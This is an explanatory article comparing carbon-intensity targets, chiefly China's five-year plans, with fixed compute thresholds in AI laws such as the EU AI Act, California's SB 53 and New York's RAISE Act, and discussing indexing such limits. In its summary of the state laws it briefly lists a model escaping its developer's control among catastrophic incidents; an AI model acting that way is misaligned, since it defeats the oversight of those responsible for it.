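# Carbon-intensity targets, fixed compute thresholds for AI, and proposals to index them

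## What are intensity targets and compute thresholds?

A carbon-intensity target is a government limit on carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which training an artificial intelligence (AI) model brings the developer legal duties or closer scrutiny. These rules developed separately in climate policy and AI regulation, but both attach a legal number to something that keeps growing, and critics of each complain about how the rule works as that growth continues.

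### Caps and ratios

An absolute cap limits a total quantity, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, usually tonnes of CO2 per unit of gross domestic product (GDP).

Carbon intensity is a country's emissions divided by its GDP. A hypothetical country that emits 500 million tonnes of CO2 a year and has a GDP of $1 trillion has a carbon intensity of 500 tonnes per million dollars. If its government wants a cut of one fifth, it can set an absolute cap of 400 million tonnes a year or an intensity target of 400 tonnes per million dollars of GDP. The two rules permit the same emissions if GDP does not change.

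When GDP changes, the intensity target allows a different total, but the cap does not. The total permitted under the intensity target is the target multiplied by GDP, so each additional billion dollars of output raises it by 400,000 tonnes, and each billion lost lowers it by the same amount. Governments normally measure GDP at constant prices for this purpose, since inflation alone would otherwise loosen the target. China, the largest emitter, has included intensity targets in successive five-year plans.

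An intensity target is a type of indexed target, a limit that moves automatically with some measured quantity, called the index. Here the index is GDP. The degree of indexation, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the limit follows the index. The cap above has a degree of 0. The intensity target has a degree of 1, because 10% more GDP brings 10% more allowance. A government could also choose a degree in between, so that 10% more GDP brings, for example, about 5% more allowance.

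### Counting operations

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training means running a great deal of data through the model and adjusting the parameters bit by bit to improve its outputs. The arithmetic this takes is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as digits plus an exponent. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

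Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that many AI developers used in the early 2020s. It can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, for instance 5,300 chips for ten weeks, and 10^26 takes ten times as many. Real runs need more chip-weeks, because chips seldom sustain their rated speed.

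There is less agreement on which compute to count toward the total. Developers first pre-train a model in one very long run on a broad mass of data, then refine it by fine-tuning on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward signal for good outputs. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune the same model again and again, which would make recounting impractical. By contrast, California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and a recital of the EU's AI Act adds the generation of synthetic training data. The broader count now looks safer, because the 1% figure dates from 2024 and may not hold for models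 that owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

### The thresholds in law

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers of models above it had to notify the federal government, report how they protected their models' parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Before that, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which combined the same threshold with a $100 million cost test, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Four later laws include compute thresholds.

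| Law | Threshold | Status in October 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a transparency report at release; report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
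| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, with faster incident reports; large developers also file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |

The EU's AI Act classes some general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the Act's recitals, which give major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples. A model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, says a model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeded a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also place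 a model in the category by its own decision, whatever its training compute.

The three American laws follow one template, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) counts Illinois as the third state to adopt it. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Governor Hochul signed a first version of New York's law in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

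The template has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places lighter requirements on the smaller developers. When they release a new model, they must publish a short report covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

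Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of the models. A single incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

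None of these laws forbids training a model of any size. New York's comes closest to setting a condition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed one, contains a similar rule starting in January 2027. Both rules amount to registration, since a company that has filed and paid can train a model of any size. A compute threshold is therefore better described as a trigger for obligations than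 as a limit, whereas a carbon target does limit what it measures, at least on paper.

The state laws define a "frontier" model as any broad general-purpose model trained with more than a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. In ordinary use, "frontier" refers to the most capable models, or the largest training runs, at a given date. The two definitions cover the same models only while the best models take more than 10^26 operations to train and the rest take fewer.

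### Why lawmakers chose compute

A count of arithmetic operations is an odd thing to regulate in laws aimed at dangerous capabilities, and its appeal is mostly practical. A developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can estimate the total before training starts, but nobody can test what a model is able to do until the model exists. This matters under the state laws because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

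California's legislature wrote these preferences into SB 53, which instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it should favour definitions that let a company know before training whether the law covers it, that are simple to apply, and that someone other than the developer can verify. Training compute does well on all three counts. Heim and Koessler point out in its favour that the company renting out the chips can confirm how much computing took place without learning anything about the developer's methods.

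The European Commission, in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, estimated that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs tens of millions. A threshold at that level therefore leaves out university groups and small firms without an explicit exemption. In SB 53's findings, California's lawmakers mention the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The revenue test in the state laws also serves this purpose, presumably because lawmakers did not trust compute alone to spare small companies the heaviest duties.

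Compute thresholds would be of little use if training compute were unrelated to risk. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. More compute lowers loss fairly predictably, and lower loss tends to come with greater capability. Greater capability tends to bring greater risk, partly because many skills are useful for harm as well as good and partly because people rely more on a more capable system. Heim and Koessler also think the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator would want.

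Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, since a model may be harmless despite using a lot of compute or harmful despite using little. They conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and should base developers' obligations on that examination. Pistillo and colleagues also treat the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. An alternative is a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do in tests. It would be closer to the actual concern, but the tests are harder to run and their results come later.

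### What efficiency does to the count

The scaling argument is conditional. Heim and Koessler say that compute is directly related to capability for a given model architecture and training algorithm, and researchers change both frequently.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a model gains per FLOP of training, and algorithmic progress is the improvement in that efficiency over time. Suppose that in some base year a developer needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that passes a certain set of tests. A few years later, someone finds a training method that is three times as efficient, so a developer can reach the same scores with 10^24 FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year, so the new run has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A legal threshold in FLOP applies only to the run's training compute, which is 10^24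 FLOP.

Article 51 mentions better hardware and better algorithms together, but they have different effects. A faster or cheaper chip lowers the price of a FLOP, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. A better algorithm gets more out of each FLOP, so a developer can reach a given capability without crossing the threshold.

A threshold could be written in effective compute, which Heim and Koessler consider a better proxy for risk than the raw count but much harder to measure. The raw count follows from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The efficiency multiplier depends on how a base-year method would have performed in place of the current one, and that can vary with the capability tested. How fast the multiplier grows is a contested empirical question.

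Critics of intensity targets object that the emissions limit changes with economic growth and want it fixed, while critics of compute thresholds want a fixed limit to be adjustable.

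## How can emissions rise while an intensity target is met?

Since emissions equal carbon intensity times GDP, a fall in intensity by a fraction c over a period in which GDP grows by a fraction g gives

emissions at the end = emissions at the start × (1 − c) × (1 + g)

Emissions rise whenever (1 − c) × (1 + g) is greater than 1, where c is the fractional cut in intensity and g is fractional GDP growth over the same period. It takes 25% growth to offset a 20% cut in intensity, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. That is not a lot of growth over five years for a middle-income country, since it requires 4.6% a year.

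China's fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026–2030, sets a binding target of a 17% cut in CO2 per unit of GDP. If China exactly meets the target, emissions stay level when GDP in 2030 is 20.5% higher than in 2025 (1/0.83), which means growth of about 3.8% a year.

| Average GDP growth per year, 2026–2030 | GDP in 2030 (2025 = 100) | Emissions allowed in 2030 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 115.9 | 96.2 |
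| 3.8% | 120.5 | 100.0 |
| 4.5% | 124.6 | 103.4 |
| 5% | 127.6 | 105.9 |

*China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, an analysis by Myllyvirta and Schäpe for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), estimates that the 17% target lets emissions rise by 3–6% if GDP grows by 4.5–5.0% a year. The estimate uses the same calculation as the last two rows of the table, with no model of the energy system, so the growth rate is the main thing open to dispute. Raising it from 4% to 5% a year adds almost five percentage points to the emissions allowed in 2030, or nearly 600 million tonnes a year on a base of about 12 billion. The plan has no five-year growth figure, only a promise to keep growth "within a reasonable range" and set a number each year, so nobody can convert the 17% into tonnes in advance.

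The government's target for 2026 alone is a 3.8% cut in intensity, which matches the 3.8% break-even growth rate only by coincidence. Myllyvirta and Schäpe estimate that this one-year target allows emissions to rise by 0.5–1.0%.

### China's record since 2009

China made carbon intensity its main climate commitment in November 2009, just before the Copenhagen climate conference, when it pledged to cut intensity by 40–45% from the 2005 level by 2020. Its five-year intensity targets began in 2011. In the table below, emissions up to 2020 are rounded from the Global Carbon Project's series, which covers CO2 from fossil fuels and cement. The 2021–2025 row uses figures from *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026), a Carbon Brief analysis.

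| Period | Target cut in intensity | Reported cut | Emissions at start and end (billion tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2020 (the 2009 pledge) | 40–45% | 48.4% | about 5.9 → about 11 |
| 2011–2015 | 17% | about 20% | about 8.6 → about 9.9 |
| 2016–2020 | 18% | 18.8% | about 9.9 → about 11 |
| 2021–2025 | 18% | 12.4% on the old method; 17.7% on the new | 11.2 → 11.9 on the new official figures; about 12.3 on Myllyvirta's reconstruction |
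| 2026–2030 | 17% | not yet known | – |

China comfortably exceeded its 2009 pledge to cut carbon intensity, but its emissions rose by more than 80% between 2005 and 2020. Its economy grew to roughly three and a half times its 2005 size, far outweighing a fall of nearly half in intensity.

The 2011–2015 plan is a shorter example. GDP grew by a little under 8% a year, or about 46% over the five years, so the target of a 17% cut in intensity would have allowed emissions to rise by about 21%. China reported a deeper cut of about 20%, which implies a rise of roughly 16%. The emissions series shows a rise of about 15%, which is close given that the two sources do not count exactly the same things.

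The 2021–2025 plan set a target of cutting carbon intensity by 18%. Analysts thought this achievable at the time and expected China to manage 20% or more, according to *Q&A* (Patel, 2026), Carbon Brief's explainer on the next five-year plan. But growth during and after the pandemic relied heavily on energy-intensive industry, and the annual cuts reported by the statistics bureau added up to only 12.4%. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, acknowledged that the targets had become harder to meet and blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions. In March 2026, however, the next five-year plan put the 2021–2025 cut at 17.7%.

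### What the government changed

The old measure covered CO2 from fossil fuels burned for energy, plus the coal, oil and gas that chemical plants use as raw material (known as "non-energy use"). It left out process emissions, which come from the chemistry of production itself, as when a cement kiln breaks down limestone. The new measure includes process emissions. Myllyvirta infers that it also drops non-energy use, so that carbon ending up in a plastic pipe no longer counts as emitted. The government has never published a definition of carbon intensity, so the best clue is a footnote in the statistics bureau's latest annual communiqué, which refers to CO2 from "energy activities and industrial production".

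Both changes lowered the five-year total. The new measure added emissions from cement, and cement output fell by 30% between 2020 and 2025 as construction slumped. It also dropped non-energy use of fossil fuels, which grew from 7% to 13% of China's fossil fuel consumption over the same period.

The formula at the start of this section gives the change in emissions implied by a reported intensity cut and reported GDP growth. Myllyvirta applied it to both sets of figures and found that the old ones imply a 14% rise in emissions from 2020 to 2025, and the new ones 7%. In tonnes, the rise falls from 1,430 million to 690 million, a difference about equal to Germany's annual emissions. In March, he and Schäpe had calculated rises of 13% and 6%. Those estimates correspond to GDP growth of about 29% over the five years, and the later ones to about 30%, so a small change in the GDP data would account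 for the discrepancy between the two pairs.

Myllyvirta then tried to close the gap using published data on production and fuel use. Falling cement output lowers the old total by about 300 million tonnes. Additional carbon stored in products such as plastics and rubber lowers it by about 100 million, while burning more plastic waste and making more metal add about 60 million. He estimates a rise of about 1,070 million tonnes under the new scope, which leaves about 380 million tonnes that he cannot explain. With GDP up by 29–30%, a rise of 1,070 million tonnes would mean that intensity fell by about 15–16%. That is more than 12.4% but less than both the reported 17.7% and the 18% target.

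He sees two possible explanations for the rest. Either the new scope excludes some emissions that it appears to include, or officials are failing to record some emissions within it. He leans towards missing records, and suspects the chemical industry in particular. China's official inventories show process emissions from chemicals rising by 13% from 2018 to 2021, while the non-energy use of fossil fuels rose by 29%. When a plant makes plastics feedstock from coal, only about 30% of the carbon ends up in the product, and the plant emits the rest. For stored carbon to explain the whole gap, products would have had to lock up an additional 500 million tonnes of CO2, but the output data support only about 110 million.

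This analysis is strong, but it depends on his reconstruction of a definition that nobody outside the Chinese government has seen. Ryna Cui of the University of Maryland, whom Carbon Brief asked for an outside view, agreed that the change was unclear and said limited data made it hard to fully verify. China is due to submit a transparency report to the UN by the end of 2026, which should show more of the method.

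### Did the new definition weaken the target?

*China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, a Dialogue Earth article by three specialists at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, a Beijing think tank, defends the change. They estimate that intensity fell by 13–15% on the old scope, slightly more than Myllyvirta's figure, and concede that the timing makes the last plan's result look closer to its target. Their main argument is that local governments had little reason to control process emissions from cement, steel and chemicals while the five-year targets excluded them. The targets now include these emissions, so any rebound in cement will also count if construction recovers.

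They also argue that the change cannot loosen China's international pledge, made under the Paris Agreement, to cut intensity by more than 65% from 2005 levels by 2030. China reports progress on that pledge through national emissions inventories that follow UN guidelines, which the number in an annual communiqué does not alter. They think inferring emissions from any intensity figure is risky, because each economic census revises GDP data.

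The warning about GDP is fair, and revisions to GDP can move measured intensity in either direction. If statisticians find that the economy was 1% larger than they had thought, intensity falls by about 1% even though emissions haven't changed. But this does not justify the 7% figure. If intensity fell by 13–15%, as the defenders estimate, and GDP grew by about 30%, emissions on the old scope rose by about 10–13%.

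The two sides also differ over coal-to-chemicals, the fast-growing business of making plastics and fertiliser ingredients from coal. The Beijing paper welcomes its inclusion in the target, while Myllyvirta thinks the reported numbers can hardly include all of its emissions. Both could be right if the target's definition covers these emissions but the reported data omit some of them, and this explanation best fits the published evidence.

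The redefinition matters most for the 2030 pledge. China reported that by 2020 it had cut intensity by 48.4% from the 2005 level, which leaves 51.6 if 2005 is 100. The pledge requires 35 or less by 2030. On the old method, intensity fell a further 12.4% by 2025, which puts the index at 45.2 and leaves a cut of about 23%, the figure Patel gives for what the new plan would have needed. On the new method, the fall was 17.7%, which puts the index at 42.5 and leaves a cut of between 17% and 18%, very close to the plan's 17% target. The second calculation combines a new-scope figure for 2020–2025 with an old-scope figure for the years before, which a careful inventory would not do, so it is open to reasonable objection. It does explain why a 17% target could look sufficient in Beijing.

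Myllyvirta and Schäpe write, with little working, that emissions would have had to fall by 2% by 2030 without the revision. That figure matches a 23% cut in intensity with GDP growth of 5% a year for five years, since 0.77 × 1.276 = 0.98. At 4.5% growth, the fall would be 4%. Any 17% cut in intensity allows emissions to rise by 3–6% at those growth rates, however intensity is defined. The new definition made it possible to choose 17% and still claim to be on course for the pledge.

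Critics saw the choice as a retreat. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank, called it a "quiet recalibration" that showed how difficult the 2030 goal had become, and Myllyvirta told Patel that the revision was probably "opportunistic". Officials had already redefined energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, to exclude non-energy use of fossil fuels and energy from non-fossil sources.

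Mathias Larsen of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics accepts most of these facts but disagrees about the motive. He reads the weaker targets as insurance against a breakdown in oil and gas supply. China imports much of its oil, about half of those imports pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and coal is the fallback. Power stations would burn more coal to charge electric cars, chemical plants could switch to it from oil, and households that lost their gas heating could go back to it almost overnight. A loose target leaves room for this extra coal use. Larsen expects coal use to keep declining if there is no supply shock, and he points to China's spending on renewables, grids and green hydrogen as evidence that the government has not given up on the energy transition.

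The closure of the strait in 2026 tested Larsen's argument, and so far China has not used much of the insurance. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, found that oil use in the third quarter of 2026 was 4% lower than a year earlier. Coal use, which Larsen's argument implies would rise to fill the gap, fell by 3%. This does not refute him, since the insurance may have been worth having even if it was not needed. But an intensity target is an awkward form of insurance against an oil shock. If the shock slowed growth to 3% a year, the 17% cut would require emissions to fall by almost 4%, just when Larsen wants room for more coal. Any room comes from the choice of a 17% cut over a 23% cut. The next section discusses the economic question of whether a limit that tightens in a slump can be good for other reasons.

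### Dual control and the missing number

China's government has said for years that it intends to add a limit on total emissions, a policy it calls "dual control" of carbon because it would cover both the total and the intensity. The plan for 2021–2025 introduced the idea without a figure, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy for carrying it out in 2024. Analysts therefore looked for China's first binding national cap in the new five-year plan, but it did not include one. Myllyvirta and Schäpe note that the government's draft annual plan for 2026 described that year as the first of the transition to dual control, yet set a target only for intensity.

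Rules issued jointly by the Communist Party and the State Council in April go further for the provinces. They set up a system for grading provincial leaders on climate performance, starting with the 2026 assessment year, according to pv magazine's *China tightens carbon accountability framework strengthening structural push for renewables* (2026). Article 6, in the Chinese text in Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法》* (2026), lists total carbon emissions among the "control indicators", alongside the cut in intensity, total coal consumption, total oil consumption and the share of non-fossil energy. The party's personnel department oversees the grading and also decides on promotions, so the grades could matter more to a provincial governor than a provision in a five-year plan.

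Shanghai is one example of how a province-level government responds to such an instruction. The Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's work plan for 2026, *关于印发《上海市2026年碳达峰碳中和及节能减排重点工作安排》的通知* (2026), provides for emissions targets for the city and each district, a carbon budget, and a monitoring system to warn when a district or industry is emitting too much. If every province did the same, the provincial totals would add up to something like a national cap. It is unclear whether that cap would be tight, because nobody has published a national total for the provincial totals to fit within.

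The State Council followed in July with its plan for peaking emissions, *国务院关于印发《“十五五”碳达峰行动方案》的通知* (2026). It repeats the 17% target and adds targets for particular sectors, many of which are also ratios: CO2 per unit of industrial value added, direct emissions per square metre of building, and emissions per square metre of public offices. Officials removed parts of the plan before release, according to a note in the published text. The remaining text has one rule about quantities, which requires new high-emission industrial projects to offset their emissions with equal or larger cuts elsewhere. A separate climate change plan later that month contained no major new targets, according to Liu (2026) in *Q&A*.

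By September, CREA judged that the whole package still contained no national cap or emissions budget. CREA's *Beyond the headline targets* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the power industry. The energy plan calls for a cut of more than 10% in CO2 per unit of electricity by 2030. If power generation grows by 5% a year for five years, emissions from power stations could still rise by about 15% (0.9 × 1.276 = 1.15). CREA does note that, in the national carbon market, the government has started to shift sectors with fairly stable emissions towards a fixed total of permits.

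In 2025, Xi Jinping announced that China would cut its net emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, and "strive to do better". At a press conference reported in Global Times' *China makes significant progress in climate action, charts green path*, the vice-minister of ecology and environment, Li Gao, called this the country's first absolute reduction target covering the whole economy and every greenhouse gas. The ministry's annual report, released at the same event, repeated the 17.7% figure.

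That pledge also has a gap, because the government has not said how high emissions will peak or in which year. If they peak 5% above their present level and then fall by 7%, they end up at 1.05 × 0.93 = 0.98 of that level, a cut of about 2% from today. The intensity target for 2026–2030 is loose enough to allow a peak of roughly that height, and a higher peak makes the later, stricter-looking pledge easier to meet.

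### Emissions in 2026

China's intensity target would allow its emissions to rise, but Myllyvirta describes them as "flat or falling" since March 2024. He estimates that CO2 emissions fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly drop since the 2022 lockdowns, and by 0.5% over the year to date. Output from solar, wind and nuclear plants grew by more than twice as much as demand for electricity. Transport used 9% less oil, and electric vehicles reached 67% of car sales in September. Steel and cement production continued to shrink.

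The Global Carbon Budget for 2026 projects that China's CO2 emissions will fall by 0.9% over the full year after two years of slow growth, according to People's Daily Online's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026). The two accounts differ slightly on 2024 and 2025, but both show a fall in 2026. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects China's energy-related CO2 emissions to peak before 2030 and then fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035 under the government's stated policies.

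If emissions do fall by 0.9% this year and GDP grows by 4.5%, intensity will fall by about 5%, more than the 3.8% target. Cheap solar panels, electric cars and a construction slump, helped by an oil shock, would then be holding emissions down, rather than the target. China would need to cut intensity by only about another 12% by 2030, which leaves room for emissions to rise. With growth still at 4.5%, they could climb by more than 4% from the 2026 level without breaching the target. Myllyvirta thinks the outlook depends on energy demand, how fast clean power grows and how the government responds to a slowing economy. Past Chinese stimulus programmes have relied on construction and heavy industry, so the response could use up some of that room.

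### The American target of 2002

US emissions also fell under a target that permitted a rise. President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set absolute limits for rich countries, and in February 2002 he proposed an intensity target instead. The country would cut greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP by 18% over ten years, mostly through voluntary programmes with industry. If the economy grew by 2% a year, meeting this target exactly would leave total emissions roughly unchanged. The American economy had grown by more than 3% a year in the 1990s, and at 3% emissions would have risen by about 10%.

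By 2007 US greenhouse gas emissions were a few per cent higher than in 2002, but intensity had fallen by about a tenth, which put the country on schedule to meet its target. Then the financial crisis hit, and power companies began to burn cheap natural gas from shale in place of coal. By 2012 emissions were some 7–8% lower than in 2002 and GDP was about a fifth higher, so intensity had fallen by more than a fifth, easily beating the target.

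Most of that cut would probably have happened anyway. The White House expected intensity to fall by 14% over the decade without any new policy, so the target added four percentage points. Intensity had also fallen by about as much during the 1990s, when there was no target and emissions rose by around 14%. The recession and the shale boom, which the voluntary programmes did not cause, together changed intensity by more than those four points, so the 2012 result cannot show whether the programmes contributed anything.

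## When is a target that moves with growth better than a fixed one?

If a government knew its future GDP, it would not matter whether it set an absolute cap or an intensity target. *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps* (Ellerman and Sue Wing, 2003) starts from this point. If the hypothetical country described earlier were certain to have a GDP of $1 trillion, a cap of 400 million tonnes and a target of 400 tonnes per million dollars would allow the same emissions and cost the same to meet.

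The two targets allow different amounts of emissions when GDP differs from its forecast. If the economy grows faster than expected, the fixed cap stays the same, so the country needs more abatement, meaning cuts below what it would otherwise have emitted. If the economy grows more slowly, the emissions allowed under the intensity target fall with GDP, and that target becomes harder to meet than the cap.

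### Germany in 2010

Ellerman and Sue Wing estimated the size of these effects with an MIT model of the world economy and its emissions. For the absolute cap, they used Germany's share of the European Union's Kyoto commitment, 215 million tonnes of carbon in 2010. They set the intensity target to permit the same emissions if the German economy grew by 2.4% a year from 1995 to 2010, as the model projected. They then simulated both targets with growth of 3.7% and of 0.7% a year, which would make the economy in 2010 about a fifth larger or smaller than projected.

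| Germany in 2010 | Low growth | Expected growth | High growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted emissions, absolute cap (million tonnes of carbon) | 215 | 215 | 215 |
| Permitted emissions, intensity target | 171 | 215 | 255 |
| Carbon price, absolute cap (1995 dollars per tonne) | 0 | 148 | 324 |
| Carbon price, intensity target | 122 | 148 | 173 |
| Welfare loss, absolute cap | 0 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
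| Welfare loss, intensity target | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

With high growth, the carbon price under the cap more than doubles, and the welfare loss (how much worse off people are in the model) is two and a half times what the government expected. With low growth, the cap costs nothing, because Germany would emit less than 215 million tonnes without any policy. The intensity target would still require real cuts, which makes it the stricter rule in a slump. Critics who regard intensity targets as inherently loose tend to leave this out.

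When Ellerman and Sue Wing presented the paper, listeners often objected that it seemed unfair to demand as much from a country in recession as from any other. The two replied that most environmental regulation already does this. For example, a limit on a power station's emissions per unit of output still applies during a recession.

If the three growth cases are equally likely, average emissions are almost identical under the cap and the intensity target (215 and 214 million tonnes), but the average welfare loss is about 1.2% under the cap and 1.0% under the intensity target. The cap's average loss is higher because each further tonne of abatement costs more than the last, so the extra cost in a boom exceeds the saving in a slump. The difference is modest, and the intensity target's larger advantage is that the government has a much better idea of what it is committing to. However, the simulation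 leaves out the damage from emissions, and GDP growth is its only source of uncertainty.

The simulation also separates the form of a limit from its strictness. Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song (2009) argue in *Absolute versus Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control* that critics of President Bush's 2002 target confused the two. A series of intensity targets can produce any path of emissions that a series of caps can. On this view, emissions can rise under China's current target because a 17% cut in intensity is small, and a deeper cut would prevent the rise.

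### Partial indexation

Ellerman and Sue Wing combine the two rules in one formula, which covers every degree of indexation:

limit = (1 − h) × fixed cap + h × target intensity × actual GDP

Here h is the degree of indexation, from 0 for the absolute cap to 1 for the intensity target. The country above has a cap of 400 million tonnes, a target intensity of 400 tonnes per million dollars and an expected GDP of $1 trillion. With h at 0.5, its limit is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 440 = 420 million tonnes if GDP turns out to be $1.1 trillion, and 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 360 = 380 million if GDP is $0.9 trillion. If the forecast is right, the limit is 400 million whatever the value of h.

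Sue Wing and colleagues worked out the best value of h for a government that wants the amount of abatement to be as predictable as possible. Abatement is baseline emissions (what the country would emit without the policy) minus the limit. Under a fixed cap, any surprise in baseline emissions becomes a surprise in abatement. Indexing cancels part of it, provided that emissions and GDP tend to miss their forecasts in the same direction. The formula is

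best h = correlation × (variation in emissions ÷ variation in GDP) ÷ (fixed cap ÷ expected baseline emissions)

The correlation between baseline emissions and GDP is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. Variation here means the standard deviation as a percentage of the expected value.

Sue Wing and colleagues estimated the formula's inputs from how much the US Department of Energy's successive forecasts for the year 2000 moved as the year approached. For China, the forecasts varied by 6.1% for emissions and 14.8% for GDP, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two. With a cap 5% below baseline, the best h is 0.64 × (6.1 ÷ 14.8) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.28, so GDP 10% above forecast should raise the limit by 2.8%. The best h was 0.10 for Japan, 0.35 for the United States, 0.71 for the European members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and 1.00 for the former Soviet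 Union.

If the correlation is positive, a well-chosen partial index always makes abatement more predictable than a fixed cap, but an index set at more than twice the best degree makes it less predictable. On these figures, a full intensity target was therefore a worse choice than a fixed cap for China, Japan, the United States, Canada and Mexico, and a better one for Europe and the former Soviet Union.

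### Newell and Pizer's rule

Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, add the damage from pollution to the calculation. They compare each rule with an ideal limit, which is the one the regulator would have set if it had known the true cost of abatement in advance. At that limit, cutting one more tonne would cost as much as the damage it would prevent.

They concentrate on full indexation, because they found few if any partly indexed rules in practice. The American phase-down of lead in petrol, for instance, set a number of grams per gallon, so the permitted total varied in proportion to the gallons produced. Their result is that a fully indexed limit beats a fixed one when

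variation in the index ÷ variation in the ideal limit < about 2 × their correlation

Suppose GDP comes in 4% above forecast and, judging by past experience, the regulator should expect the ideal emissions limit to be 2% higher as a result. A fixed limit is then 2% too tight, and an intensity target, which raises the limit by 4%, is 2% too loose. The two rules are equally good in Newell and Pizer's model, where errors of equal size do equal harm in either direction. If the ideal limit rises by 3%, the intensity target misses by 1% and the fixed limit by 3%, so indexing is better. If it rises by only 1%, those errors are reversed and the fixed limit is better.

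An index can over-correct if it swings much more widely than the ideal limit does, or if the two are only weakly related, in which case most of the index's movement is noise that the rule passes on to the actual limit. Economists at EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, applied similar reasoning to fuel-economy standards that vary with vehicle size. They found that future demand for vehicle size is so predictable that the best standard hardly varies with size.

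Newell and Pizer's rule assumes that the damage per tonne is unrelated to the index. If damage per tonne tends to be high when the index is high, the case shifts towards a fixed limit, because indexing loosens the limit when each tonne does the most harm. The opposite pattern strengthens the case for indexing. The assumption matters little for CO2, since the harm depends on what the whole world has emitted over many decades and hardly at all on one country's GDP in one year. It matters more for AI thresholds, because better algorithms change what a developer can do with each FLOP.

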